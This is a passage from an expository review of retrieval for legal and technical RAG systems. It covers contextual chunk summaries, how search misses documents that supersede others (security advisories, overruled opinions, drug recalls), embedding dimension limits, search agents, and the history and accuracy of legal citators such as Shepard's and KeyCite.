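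Cutting documents into passages can also hide which document a passage comes from. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) found that in a pool of 362 non-disclosure agreements, over 95% of retrieved passages came from a document other than the one with the answer. These agreements repeat the same standard clauses and differ mainly in details such as names and dates.

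In one example, the question was whether Evelozcity's agreement let the recipient independently develop similar information. The top result was a heading from another company's agreement. Even a clause on independent development from that agreement would not have answered the question, because a contract generally binds only its own parties.

As a remedy, Reuter and colleagues had a language model summarise each document in about 150 characters. They placed the summary at the start of each of the document's 500-character passages and embedded the two together. This roughly halved the share of retrieved passages that came from the wrong document, and the system also found more of the right text. For Evelozcity, the summary named the company and the purpose of the agreement, and the correct clause became the top result.

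General summaries did better overall than summaries designed with legal experts. Reuter and colleagues had expected the opposite, because the expert summaries included details that distinguish one agreement from another. With the expert summaries, the search found Evelozcity's agreement but returned its introduction. They suggest that dense legal detail may be hard for a small encoder to compress into one embedding together with the passage.

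The amount of added text matters too. *What the Scores Miss* (2026) evaluates a drafting tool for UK judges that retrieves single sentences from about 4,000 judgments. The worst of four versions placed a full case summary before each sentence, because the summary outweighed the sentence. The best version added only the case name, year, judge and a label for the sentence's role, such as "facts" or "reasoning".

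Added context can therefore restore information lost when a document is split into passages, such as the parties to a contract. Reuter and colleagues tested contracts and privacy policies but not statutes or court decisions, whose legal status more often changes through other documents. A summary written in 2015 could identify an opinion as a Fourth Circuit ruling on mobile homes, but not mention that the court would overrule the opinion in 2023. Someone would have to rewrite the summary after the overruling and embed the passages again.

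### When similar texts have different legal effects

Researchers had run into this problem before RAG systems became common. The EU issues directives that each member state must put into effect through its own laws. *Regulatory Compliance through Doc2Doc Information Retrieval* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) used whole directives as queries to test whether retrieval systems could find the UK laws that put them into effect, in a pool of 52,515 laws.

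For a 2006 directive on batteries, the top five BM25 results were all UK regulations on batteries, but none were the ones Chalkidis and colleagues were looking for, which ranked sixth and twelfth. Three of the five, from 2012 and 2015, amended the correct regulations, and the other two, from 1994 and 2000, predated the directive.

They also trained rerankers, which did poorly. The training examples included pairs of texts that looked alike but had opposite labels, since a law that puts a directive into effect closely resembles a law that amends it. The rerankers could not learn a consistent difference from the text and relied on the score from the first search. Filtering the results by date helped because it used information that comparing the texts had not captured well. In the batteries example, keeping only laws from the four years after the directive would remove all five wrong results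 and leave both correct ones, from 2008 and 2009.

Very high scores can also be misleading. In *What the Scores Miss*, results with a cosine of at least 0.85 often repeated the judge's draft sentence almost word for word. Such a result might come from the case the judge was working from, or from a famous passage that many judgments quote. A judge who saw ten near-copies might think ten courts had independently reached the same conclusion. The version of the tool that the legal expert ranked first had a lower average similarity (0.654) than the one ranked second (0.669). The evaluation used only eight test texts, with ten suggestions for each.

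The same tool lets judges filter by majority, concurring and dissenting opinions. A dissent, written by a judge who disagrees with the court's decision, discusses the same facts and law as the majority, often in the same vocabulary, but has no binding force. The filter depends on labels that a language model assigned based on the last 1,000 characters of each judgment.

### What clues in the text can recover

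Legal texts contain many clues to their status. Opinions name the court and the date, and an overruling opinion may include the words "we overrule". Developers could train encoders to use these clues.

An encoder could learn to match a passage that names the Fourth Circuit with a question that mentions a court in North Carolina. It could also learn to tell a statute from a textbook by its style. Putta and colleagues showed that training on legal examples can help a great deal. Their training data linked legal claims to the Supreme Court cases that settle them and, for overruled claims, also included the later case. Training raised the smallest Qwen3 encoder's average recall, counting only its top result, from 0.30 to 0.54. However, that average covers all 500 test claims, only 43 of which were overruled.

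The clues differ in how much they can reveal:

| Clue | What it can indicate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the court | Which courts the opinion could bind when issued | Whether a later act has removed its force |
| Date | How old the document is | Whether it is still in force |
| "We overrule" | That this opinion takes force from another | Nothing appears in the older opinion |
| A notice such as "repealed", added to the old text | That its status had changed when someone added the notice | Later changes, and copies without the notice |

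A document's date is especially easy to misread. *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out that a document from 2018 may state a fact that stays true until 2022, while one from 2023 may be about events in 2020.

Encoders may also miss short phrases that reverse a sentence's meaning. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a study of medical evidence retrieval, reports that dense retrievers confuse passages that share a claim's topic with passages that support the claim. To find contradicting evidence, its system uses BM25 and then keeps only sentences that match one of 23 negation patterns, on the grounds that exact matching often captures phrases such as "no evidence of" better than embeddings do.

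Later events can affect an old passage's score if the encoder is retrained. Many texts published since 2022 mention that *Dobbs* overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, and an encoder trained on them might embed passages from *Casey* differently than an older encoder did. This is an exception to the invariance argument, which assumes a fixed encoder. But an obscure ruling may appear rarely in the training data, and a private expenses policy usually won't appear at all. Every change of encoder also requires embedding the whole collection again. And if retraining moved the 2023 expenses policy away from questions about hotels, the auditor checking a 2024 trip would have more trouble finding it.

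Ordinary training methods can also discard the examples that would teach status. Zhang and colleagues' loss excludes a passage labelled irrelevant if it scores more than 0.1 above the relevant one, because such passages are often mislabelled. If a lawyer labelled the 2023 warrant opinion relevant and the overruled 2015 opinion irrelevant, and they scored 0.60 and 0.96, this rule would remove the comparison from training. For the final training stage, Zhang and colleagues also kept model-written pairs only if their cosine similarity was above 0.7, a test that the question's pairing with the 2023 opinion would fail. Both rules make sense for learning topical relevance, but developers who wanted an encoder to learn status would have to change them.

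Rerankers can use some clues better because they process the question and passage together. But *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities* (2025) finds that they too tend to make mistakes when the right passage shares few words with the question.

Better training can therefore help an encoder recover much of what an author knew when writing a document, but the encoder can learn about later events only from other texts or from information that someone adds.

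### A separate limit on the number of dimensions

Embeddings also have a mathematical limit that has nothing to do with status. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied how many different sets of results an encoder can produce when its embeddings have d numbers, or dimensions. Suppose a collection has n documents, and for every possible set of k documents there must be some question that ranks exactly those k at the top. Suppose also that each of them must score at least 2γ higher than any other document. Weller and colleagues proved that, for embeddings of length 1:

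d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof shows that questions with different correct sets of documents need embeddings at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere with d dimensions. For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 52 dimensions when k is 10 and 3,296 when k is 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have around 4,096 dimensions.

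Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents about what people like and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" Each question has two correct documents. Leading encoders struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100, while BM25 was nearly perfect. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in a smaller version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%.

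The number of dimensions does not fully explain these failures. In the smaller version, which has 46 documents, embeddings optimized directly to fit the correct answers needed only 12 dimensions, yet real encoders with many more failed. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) later proved that when each question has k correct documents in a collection of n, a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough to separate them from the rest by nearly the widest margin possible in any number of dimensions. Since log n grows slowly, even a huge collection needs few extra dimensions. The theorem shows that good embeddings exist, but an encoder trained on ordinary text may not produce them.

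This limit could matter to a system that tried to encode status in its embeddings, because each combination of court, issue and date may need its own set of results. But more dimensions, or a different kind of model, can overcome it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, answered all 1,000 LIMIT questions correctly when given all 46 documents together. A model that reads documents together can also detect that one overrules another, provided the search has found both. In the warrant example, the search with k = 2 left out the 2023 opinion. The overruling did not affect the 2015 opinion's score, and it would not have done so even if the embedding had 4,096 numbers instead of two.

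## Why the document that overrides another is hard to retrieve

In the warrant example, the search missed the overruling opinion, but the scores were invented. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) measured how often this happens with real software security advisories, US Supreme Court opinions and drug recalls. On the advisories and opinions, dense retrieval usually found the document a question was about but missed the later one that superseded it.

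### A different target for search

Ordinary retrieval returns the k documents with the highest scores. Bacellar writes this set as A_k(q) for a question q, and treats its members as *anchors*, from which a system can look for the documents now in force. The method relies on three definitions:

- The *supersession relation* d₁ ⇝ d₂ holds if d₂ deprives d₁ of force under the rules of the field. The two documents must share a *scope*, such as the same vulnerability or the same drug.
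- The *closure* of a set A, written cl(A), contains A and every document that supersedes one of its members, directly or through a chain.
- The *active frontier*, front(cl(A)), contains the members of the closure that no other document supersedes.

An ordinary system returns A_k(q), whereas Bacellar's target is front(cl(A_k(q))).

Suppose a user asks whether the maker of a hypothetical program called Alder has fixed a certain flaw, and the collection holds four documents:

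| Document | Score | Superseded by |
|---|---|---|
| A: advisory on the flaw in Alder, which recommends version 2.1 | 0.90 | B and C |
| X: advisory on a similar flaw in another program | 0.75 | Nothing |
| B: notice that withdraws Alder 2.1 in favour of 2.2 | 0.30 | C |
| C: notice that withdraws Alder 2.2 in favour of 2.3 | 0.25 | Nothing |

With k = 2, ordinary search returns A and X. The closure adds B and C. A and B then drop out because later documents supersede them, so the active frontier is C and X. X is about the wrong program, but it remains because no document supersedes it. The language model still has to identify which of the two answers the question.

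Bacellar's measure of success, TCA, is 1 if the returned set R meets two conditions and 0 otherwise:

- R includes every document in the active frontier.
- For every superseded document, R includes at least one document that supersedes it.

The set {A, X} fails because C is missing. The set {A, C, X} passes without B because C supersedes A as well. Bacellar's short summary of the second condition is stricter and would require B too, but a remark in the paper explicitly allows sets like this one. When supersession passes along chains in this way, the first condition guarantees the second for everything in the closure, so the second matters only if the system also returns documents from outside the closure.

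TCA does not require the outdated document A to be removed, so a set that contains it can still pass. Bacellar therefore recommends removing superseded documents before the model writes an answer. In the experiments on real documents, each question had one superseding document, so TCA@5 is the share of questions for which that document was among the first five results.

### The mismatch theorem

Bacellar's first theorem covers questions that share no vocabulary with the superseding document. The proof constructs collections in which that document's score and its chance of ranking in the top k both approach zero as the collection grows. A system can then have good recall for documents on the topic, because it returns the anchor every time, and still have a TCA of 0.

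To see why size matters, suppose the superseding document is one of 1,000 documents that all score zero for a question, and the software breaks ties at random. If the anchor takes the first of five places, the superseding document has a 4 in 1,000 chance of taking one of the other four. With 100,000 such documents, the chance falls to 4 in 100,000.

A second theorem shows that any system that always succeeds on such collections must find the superseding document by its scope or date, because the document's similarity to the question does not help identify it.

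Bacellar illustrated this with invented records of employees' share trading. In one type of case, an employee gets permission to trade a share, and a later ban on trading it, called a blackout, cancels the permission. In a collection of 12,250 records, the blackout notice ranked about 450th on average for questions about the permission, and neither BM25 nor dense retrieval ever placed it in the top five. A reranker did no better, even though it had the true list of which records superseded which, because it could only reorder the first 20 results.

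This gap is smaller in real documents. For 120 security advisories, Bacellar compared a user's question with two texts: the disclosure, which describes the vulnerability, and the release note for the version that fixes it. The average BM25 score was 9.73 for the disclosure and 6.45 for the release note. With common words removed, the question and the disclosure shared 3.7% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 1.4% for the question and the release note. The disclosure was the closer match in about 97% of cases.

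The release note is harder to retrieve because it lists what has changed, while the disclosure explains what an attacker can do, which is also what a worried user asks about. Programmers' records of their fixes can also differ in wording from disclosures. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PatchHolmes*, note that a disclosure may name the symptom, such as a "buffer overflow", where the programmer who fixed it wrote "out-of-bounds read". *PatchSeeker* (2025) gives an example of a fix whose whole description is "[SECURITY-3037]".

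The theorem proves only that such collections can exist. A BM25 score of 6.45 is well above zero, so real release notes don't fully meet the theorem's assumption. The assumption is also harder to justify for encoders, since developers train them to match texts that share no words. Researchers therefore have to measure whether an encoder gives a superseding document a low score.

### Looking up what came later

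Bacellar's alternative first uses BM25 or an encoder to find the anchor, which is easy to find because it resembles the question. The system then takes an identifier from the anchor's metadata, looks it up in an index, and puts the matching later document at the top of the results. For security advisories, the identifier is the CVE number, a standard reference for a publicly known vulnerability.

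Three things can go wrong, and Bacellar expresses them as a product:

TCA = R_anchor × φ × R_frontier

R_anchor is the probability that the search finds the anchor. The scope ratio φ is 1/κ, where κ is the number of separate chains of documents that share the anchor's scope. R_frontier is the probability that the system then identifies the document at the end of the right chain.

For example, suppose the search finds the anchor for 90 of 100 questions. The index lists documents by program only, and every program has two vulnerabilities, each with its own chain, so φ is 0.5 and the system picks the right chain for 45 questions. It then finds the end of that chain 80% of the time, which leaves 36 correct results:

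0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

A perfect first search would raise this value only to 0.40. Indexing the documents by vulnerability would make φ equal to 1 and raise the value to 0.72.

Bacellar also proves that a system that can use only scopes and dates cannot exceed R_anchor × φ in the worst case. If κ chains look the same by scope and date, swapping which one is correct would change nothing the system can detect, so it picks the right one at most 1/κ of the time.

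The idea is useful, but the mathematics has flaws. The paper defines φ by counting documents, but this proof counts chains. The two counts can differ, since a scope may contain a single chain of three documents. One of Bacellar's examples also contradicts the product formula. In that example, the search always finds the anchor, two chains share the scope, and the system's rules always select the correct chain. The formula gives 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, but this system would succeed every time.

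The formula would be correct if φ were the probability that a particular system chooses the right chain once it has the anchor, because it would then follow from the ordinary rules of probability. But nobody can calculate that probability from the collection alone, because it also depends on the system.

### Advisories, opinions and recalls

In the three main experiments, Bacellar measured how often the superseding document appeared in the top five retrieved results. Dense retrieval used MiniLM, an encoder with 22 million parameters.

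| Test | Documents in the collection | Dense | BM25 | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159 security advisories | 2,318 | 0.270 | 0.138 | 0.975 |
| 122 Supreme Court overrulings | 244 | 0.172 | 0.893 | 0.926 |
| 500 drug recalls | 3,000 | 0.064 | 0.004 | 0.774 |

For the security test, Bacellar paired each disclosure with the release note for the fix and added 2,000 synthetic disclosures. A language model wrote questions that described each flaw without its CVE number and asked whether it had been fixed. BM25 placed the right disclosure in the top five for 97.5% of the questions but the release note for only 13.8%.

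The wording of the question made a large difference. When the question named the product and the CVE number, BM25 found the release note 64.1% of the time, while MiniLM's result fell to 13.2%. BM25 probably matched the product name, since none of the release notes contained the CVE number.

Bacellar tried several ways of improving the search without an index. One method, HyDE, has a language model write an imaginary release note and searches for documents that resemble it. It found the real note for only 15.1% of questions, because the imaginary notes kept the vocabulary of the vulnerability. A reranker that combined the top 20 results from BM25 and dense retrieval reached 23.3%. Bacellar attributes the reranker's low rate to release notes missing from the candidates. But MiniLM alone had the note in its top ten for 36.5% of questions, so the reranker must also have ranked some notes too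 low.

Larger encoders did not help either. Bacellar tested seven, with 22 million to 335 million parameters, and they scored between 0.214 and 0.283. In the E5 family, scores fell from 0.264 to 0.239 to 0.214 as size increased, and Bacellar concludes that scale amplifies the error. The drop amounts to only eight questions, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. The pattern also doesn't hold for the BGE family, where the smallest encoder scored 0.252 and the two larger ones 0.283. All seven encoders are small by current standards, since the largest Qwen3 encoder has about 8 billion parameters.

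In the drug test, the questions named a medical condition and asked whether the drug for it was still approved, without naming the drug. Recall notices mostly describe lots, contamination and sterility, and only 8.2% contained any clinical term. BM25 found the right notice for 2 of the 500 questions. The two-stage system did much better but often picked the wrong drug, because several drugs treat the same condition. Leaving out the drug's name makes the test unusually hard, and adding it might help BM25 as much as the product name did in the security test.

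### Why keyword retrieval works on court opinions

The legal questions followed a template, such as "Is *Plessy v. Ferguson* still good law and controlling precedent?" An opinion that overrules *Plessy* has to name it. Each case name is rare in the collection, so BM25 weights it heavily and ranks the overruling opinion highly.

When a user asks whether a case is "good law" or "controlling precedent", those phrases do not help retrieve the opinion that overruled it. Bacellar examined 82 excerpts from opinions that overruled earlier cases and found that 88% contained words such as "overrule" or "abrogate", but none contained either of the user's phrases. The query and the opinion therefore match only on the case name.

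Direct BM25 search (0.893) even beat the two-stage system that used BM25 to find its anchor (0.836). Under Bacellar's third theorem, no system can find the superseding document more often than its first stage finds the anchor, but the theorem assumes that the question and the superseding document share no vocabulary. Here they share a case name, which the later opinion may well repeat more often than the original does.

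The table's two-stage figure of 0.926 comes from a version that found the anchor by dense retrieval. Bacellar reported the better anchor method for each field. With only 122 questions, the 95% confidence intervals for BM25 (0.826 to 0.936) and this version (0.865 to 0.961) overlap, so the test doesn't show which is better.

BM25's advantage also depends on the user knowing the name of the case. Putta and colleagues also used their claims about Supreme Court law, which leave out party names, to search for the cases that settled them. BM25's top five results contained an average of 22% of the right cases, compared with 32% for MiniLM and 54% for the smallest Qwen3 encoder. Few of these claims involved an overruling, so the figures measure how well each method finds relevant cases in general. But they suggest that keyword retrieval would do much worse if the user asked about segregated railway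 carriages without mentioning *Plessy*.

Truncation, rather than the meaning of the texts, may explain MiniLM's low score on the opinions. MiniLM ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces, according to its model card, which luciancap001 quotes in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*. Bacellar placed each case's name at the start of its opinion, where MiniLM could use it to find the older case. But if the experiment embedded each opinion as a single text, MiniLM would have missed any later passage that named the case being overruled. An ordinary RAG system would avoid this problem because it embeds an opinion passage by passage.

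### How much depends on the index

The two-stage system starts with an index that pairs the documents correctly. In the security test, every disclosure's identifier led to exactly one release note, so the lookup never failed. The result of 0.975 is therefore the rate at which BM25 found the disclosure. It shows how much a complete record of supersession helps, but not whether a system could build one from the documents.

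Real records are often incomplete. Bacellar also searched OSV.dev, a public database of software vulnerabilities, and found that even with the correct CVE numbers, it covered only 23 of the 159 vulnerabilities and led to the release note for 14 of them. Yang and colleagues report that the major vulnerability databases lack a link to the fix for 60% to 63% of their entries.

An incomplete record of which documents replace others may do more harm than no record. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked language models to check answers that cited internet standards that had since been replaced. The models had the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new standards. For 24 replacements, Shah and colleagues deleted the link between the two standards from the record, which then listed the old one as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors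 from the titles, dates and abstracts alone, but only 1 when it also had the incomplete record. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 17 without the record and 9 with it.

The choice of documents in the security test may also have exaggerated the failure of ordinary search. All 2,000 synthetic documents were disclosures, so the collection contained 2,159 disclosures and only 159 release notes. Questions that describe vulnerabilities will match disclosures better than release notes. A search restricted to the 159 release notes would be a useful comparison.

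A more basic problem with the drug test is that the right answer to "Is this drug still approved?" is often yes, because a recall of particular batches leaves the approval standing. Similarly, a release note does not make a disclosure false, since anyone running the old version is still vulnerable. In both fields the user needs information from the later document, so failing to retrieve it matters. But only the court opinions are a clear test of whether search finds a document that overrides another.

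Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. For the same 159 security questions, MiniLM's result is 0.270 in one table and 0.283 in another, while E5-large's is 0.252 in the first table and 0.214 in the second. The difference for E5-large is nearly as large as the whole decline that Bacellar reports within the E5 family. Bacellar also describes the dense method as a comparison of weighted word counts in an appendix, but as embedding-based in the main text. Finally, he equates the average φ in the drug test with the share of questions that have a single chain. These could be equal only if φ were 0 for every other question, but it is 0.5 for questions with two chains.

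None of this explains the difference between 0.270 and 0.975, but it does affect Bacellar's argument that better encoders cannot help. To support that argument, Bacellar trained MiniLM on 127 of the security pairs, and its score fell from 0.500 to 0.438. These scores match 16 and 14 correct answers on the remaining 32 pairs, so the drop is probably two questions. Putta and colleagues greatly improved the smallest Qwen3 encoder by training it on 5,794 claims. They did not test superseding documents in particular, but 127 examples may well be far too few.

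### What a missing document does to the answer

Bacellar gave the top five results for each security question to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and asked whether a patch existed. The correct answer was always yes.

| Retrieval | Release note in the top five | Answered "patched" | Answered "not patched" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 28.3% | 61.0% | 39.0% |
| Two-stage | 97.5% | 82.4% | 16.4% |

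With dense retrieval, nearly all the wrong answers came from questions where the release note was missing. For these questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered 54% of the time that no patch existed. Someone relying on that answer might leave a system exposed despite an available fix. The documents contained no evidence that a patch was absent, so a better answer would have been that they didn't settle the question.

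The model also answered "patched" for 97 questions, although dense retrieval had found the release note for only 45, so at least 52 of those answers must have had some other basis. The model may have guessed, or the disclosures may have mentioned a fix. A model that always answered "patched" would have scored 100%, so the test couldn't detect whether a model would wrongly call an unpatched flaw patched.

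Still, other models also give wrong answers when they have only outdated documents. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found that such documents flipped 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's.

### Replacing a text and cancelling it

Bacellar's results may seem to conflict with Putta and colleagues' finding that contradictory claims usually have similar embeddings. If a new rule resembles the old one, a search that finds the old rule should often find the new one too.

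The results differ because Putta and colleagues compared short claims in one style, while Bacellar compared users' questions with whole documents written for other purposes. Both results can hold in the expenses example. The embeddings of the two hotel limits should be fairly close, but the replacement notice may be far from both limits and from the employee's question.

Documents that override others can therefore cause two different problems, depending on whether they restate the subject in full or change only part of it. Of Shah and colleagues' 48 pairs of old and new internet standards, 33 had nearly identical titles. The abstracts in those pairs had a median similarity of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 that compares the characters of two texts. For standards that only updated part of an older one, the median was 0.17, even when the titles were nearly the same.

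When the new text restates the old one, search will probably find both but may rank them in the wrong order. In *StaleBench* (2026), a test of stored facts that change over time, a system that kept every version returned the current one among the top five results 98.5% of the time but ranked it first only 46.4% of the time, about as often as random choice would. Every version mentioned the person or thing named in the question, so small accidental differences decided the order. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, a 2026 account of a deployed system, likewise concludes that no fixed difference in similarity can separate a governing document from one that merely reads like it.

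Some documents, such as recall notices and short repeals, cancel or change an earlier one without restating it. The main risk is that the search never finds them. *Negation is Not Semantic* describes a similar difficulty in medicine, where evidence against a claim is rare and worded differently from evidence for it. Its system fetches 1,000 candidates when looking for contradictions and 100 when looking for support.

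A change in the law can produce two texts, an amending act and an updated statute. The amending act contains only the new wording and may not resemble a question about the statute, so if a collection contains the old statute and the amending act, a search may miss the change. The updated statute is almost identical to the old version, so if the collection contains both, a search may return the wrong one. In one UK example from *VersionRAG* (2025), the edit is about a thousandth of the document's length. A developer therefore needs to know which texts are in the collection before choosing a remedy.

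### Stronger encoders and search agents

Yang and colleagues used a much larger encoder, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. For each of 809 known vulnerabilities, their system was given the affected program and had to find the commit (a recorded change to the program's code) that fixed the vulnerability. The first stage combined BM25, the Qwen3 encoder and a preference for commits made close to the dates when the vulnerability was registered and published.

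This first stage ranked the correct commit first for 32.6% of vulnerabilities and in the top five for 63.3%. The top-five figure is much higher than the 27.0% that MiniLM achieved on Bacellar's release notes, but the tasks are different. Here the system already knows the program, which gives it part of the scope, and the dates provide information that the texts may lack. The result supports Bacellar's view that scope and time are important, and it shows that resemblance can still help a great deal once a system has them.

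The choice of encoder also mattered. In a pilot, the Qwen3 encoder alone ranked the right commit first 43.4% of the time. Another encoder, built on the same model and top of a general leaderboard, did so only 12.7% of the time. Bacellar found that E5-large, which was among the top ten on a different leaderboard, did worse than the much smaller MiniLM. Developers who choose an encoder by its general ranking may therefore get one that is poor at finding superseding documents.

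Yang and colleagues then added an agent, a language model that can take several steps and use tools. It could view a list of the first 100 candidates and open promising ones, usually between 3 and 10, to compare them before choosing. This raised the share of correct first choices from 32.6% to 60.0%. The agent still depended on the quality of the search, reaching 57.1% with candidates from the Qwen3 encoder alone and 39.7% with candidates from BM25 alone. All 809 vulnerabilities already had an identified fix, which may have made them easier than the many that lack one.

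An agent could in principle carry out both of Bacellar's stages without a special index by reading the disclosure, noting the product's name and searching for later releases. BM25 improved from 13.8% to 64.1% when questions named the product and CVE number, which suggests that this approach would often work.

However, the agent has to initiate that second search. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, found that agents answering questions about Chinese law rarely put dates or other time limits in their queries, even though the law that applied depended on the year. Rewording a query may not help either. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes searches that kept returning the same passages on a neighbouring topic even when the agent phrased its query very differently. In one case, an agent searched thirteen times for information about a software plugin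 without finding either of the documents it needed, and wrongly concluded that the plugin was deprecated.

In Putta and colleagues' test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged 57.4% of the legal claims correctly with unrestricted web search and 60.0% without it. With search, it also identified slightly fewer of the right cases, partly because the search returned cases that were only loosely related or were not on the list of correct answers.

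## How citators record whether a source is still good law

American lawyers usually check whether a case has been overruled by looking it up in a citator, rather than by searching for the overruling opinion. A citator lists the later documents that cite the case and records how they treated it. The best known are Shepard's (LexisNexis), KeyCite (Thomson Reuters' Westlaw) and BCite (Bloomberg Law).

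Citators work because courts name the cases they discuss. An opinion can cite only earlier decisions, so a reader of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* cannot follow its citations forward to *Dobbs*. A citator lists what has cited *Casey* since, including *Dobbs*.

### From a list of overruled cases to coloured flags

Simon Greenleaf, a lawyer in Gray, Maine, compiled the first American citator after he relied in court on an English decision without knowing that a later one had overruled it. The court told him the decision had no authority. *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law* (Ogden, 1993) describes how he then set out to list every overruled case he could find. His 1821 book contained about 600. Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who sent him further examples, warned him that courts sometimes reject only a single point in a case instead of overruling it outright. A reviewer's main complaint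 was that Greenleaf did not consistently note which point a later court had rejected.

Frank Shepard, a Chicago law-book salesman with no legal training, entered the citator business in 1873 or 1875. His early citators were columns of volume and page numbers on gummed paper, which an office boy would cut up and stick into the margins of the law reports. They showed where a later court had cited a case, but not whether that court had followed or rejected the case. In 1892 two lawyers from Dublin, Texas, A. C. King and H. B. Leonard, published a citator that used a letter to show how the later court had treated the case and a small raised number to show the point of law. Shepard's had both features by 1903, and Ogden finds that its basic format changed little afterwards.

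Westlaw put Shepard's online in 1980, but it was no more up to date than the printed version. A Shepard's executive told Ogden in 1992 that staff could not match citations to points of law until they received case summaries from West, the company behind Westlaw, usually about three months after each decision. KeyCite followed in the 1990s. In 1999 Shepard's signals became coloured shapes, according to LexisNexis' *Shepard's Citation Guide Part 2*.

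### How a citation becomes a flag

A citator's publisher collects the later documents that cite a case, and someone then decides how each later court treated it. Shepard's has defined labels for this, some of which Kirschenfeld (2016) quotes in *Yellow Flag Fever*, a study of how accurately citators apply them. "Distinguished by" means that the later case has different facts or needs a different application of the law. "Criticized by" means that the later court disagrees with the reasoning or result, even if it cannot change the earlier case's force.

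The hypothetical 2015 Fourth Circuit opinion on searching mobile homes might have this history:

| Later decision | What it does with the 2015 opinion | Treatment | Effect on a district court in North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, district court in North Carolina | Applies the rule to another mobile home | Followed | None |
| 2019, district court in North Carolina | Rules that a tent is different | Distinguished | None for mobile homes |
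| 2021, Sixth Circuit | Rejects the reasoning | Criticized | None |
| 2023, Fourth Circuit *en banc* | Rejects the rule | Overruled | The opinion no longer binds |

Three of these treatments count as negative, but only the last changes what the district court must do.

Editors also tie treatments to points of law where they can. They write headnotes, short numbered summaries of the points in an opinion, and the citator records which headnote a later court was discussing. Finally, the citator condenses the whole history into one symbol. For court decisions, Thomson Reuters' *About KeyCite Status Flags* gives these meanings:

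- A *red flag* means that the case is no longer good law on at least one of its points.
- A *yellow flag* means that the case has some negative history, but no court has reversed or overruled it.
- A *blue H* means that the case has some history.
- A *green C* means that other documents cite the case, but it has no direct history and no negative citations.

The 2015 opinion would probably have had a yellow flag from 2019, four years before it lost any force in North Carolina. A yellow flag can also stand for many events. Kirschenfeld counted 57 different descriptions of what had happened among 227 yellow-flagged cases.

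The meanings of the colours vary by country. In the Canadian version, red can also mean that courts in the same jurisdiction have not followed a decision, and yellow can mean that editors have not yet analysed a new treatment, according to Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite flags and icons for cases*.

### Why a red flag doesn't settle whether a case binds

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. It also ruled that a doctor facing state criminal charges could not challenge the abortion laws in federal court while the prosecution was pending. *Dobbs* overruled the first ruling in 2022 but, as the legal news site Above the Law points out, left the second in place.

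For a federal district court today, the relation B therefore has two values for the same opinion:

| Issue | Does *Roe* bind? |
|---|---|
| Does the Constitution protect a right to abortion? | No |
| Can a defendant challenge a state law in federal court during a pending state prosecution? | Yes, unless a later decision has changed the rule |

A red flag is correct under KeyCite's definition because *Roe* is no longer good law on at least one point. But a lawyer who rejected *Roe* because of the flag would lose a binding authority on the other point, as would an AI tool that hid every red-flagged case.

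Thomson Reuters has since added a red-striped flag for cases that a court has overruled only in part. The flag links to the passage on the point that is no longer good law, according to *Westlaw Precision*, an article on the company's blog, Legal Current. Above the Law's columnist inferred that *Roe* would get this flag. The flag helps, but a lawyer must still check that the point at issue is one that survives.

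Citators can also attach different labels to one case. When Kirschenfeld looked up *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, a 1994 Eleventh Circuit decision, KeyCite labeled it "declined to follow" and Shepard's labeled it "criticized", both based on the same later opinion. Kirschenfeld judged both labels accurate. A third tool, Fastcase's Bad Law Bot, had found another opinion stating that the Eleventh Circuit overruled *Mulhall* "on other grounds" in 2003. Both larger citators gave the case a yellow symbol, which does not show that a court had overruled part of it.

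According to Vanderbilt University's law library, a case may have been treated negatively on an issue other than the one a lawyer cares about, and the only way to find out is to read the later cases.

### How often citators are wrong

Paul Hellyer, a law librarian at William & Mary, published the main study of citators' accuracy in 2018. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026) recounts that he began with 73 decisions the Ninth Circuit published in January 1984. He then collected 357 pairs, each made up of one of these decisions and a later opinion that cited it, where at least one of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite had labelled the treatment negative. Hellyer read the later opinions and judged for himself how they treated the earlier decisions.

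All three citators labelled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships (15%), and they agreed in substance on the kind of negative treatment in 40 (11%). Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) gives overall failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. A failure means that the citator omitted a negative treatment, labelled it positive or neutral, or labelled it as the wrong kind of negative.

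These figures count relationships, so they do not mean that a third of flags are wrong. A case with ten negative citations can have three mislabelled and still carry the right flag. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that the opinions citators left out altogether were unpublished, which might make these omissions less of a problem for lawyers. But Hellyer could only study relationships that at least one citator had flagged. If all three missed an overruling, it would not appear in the sample, so the true rate of missed treatments could be higher.

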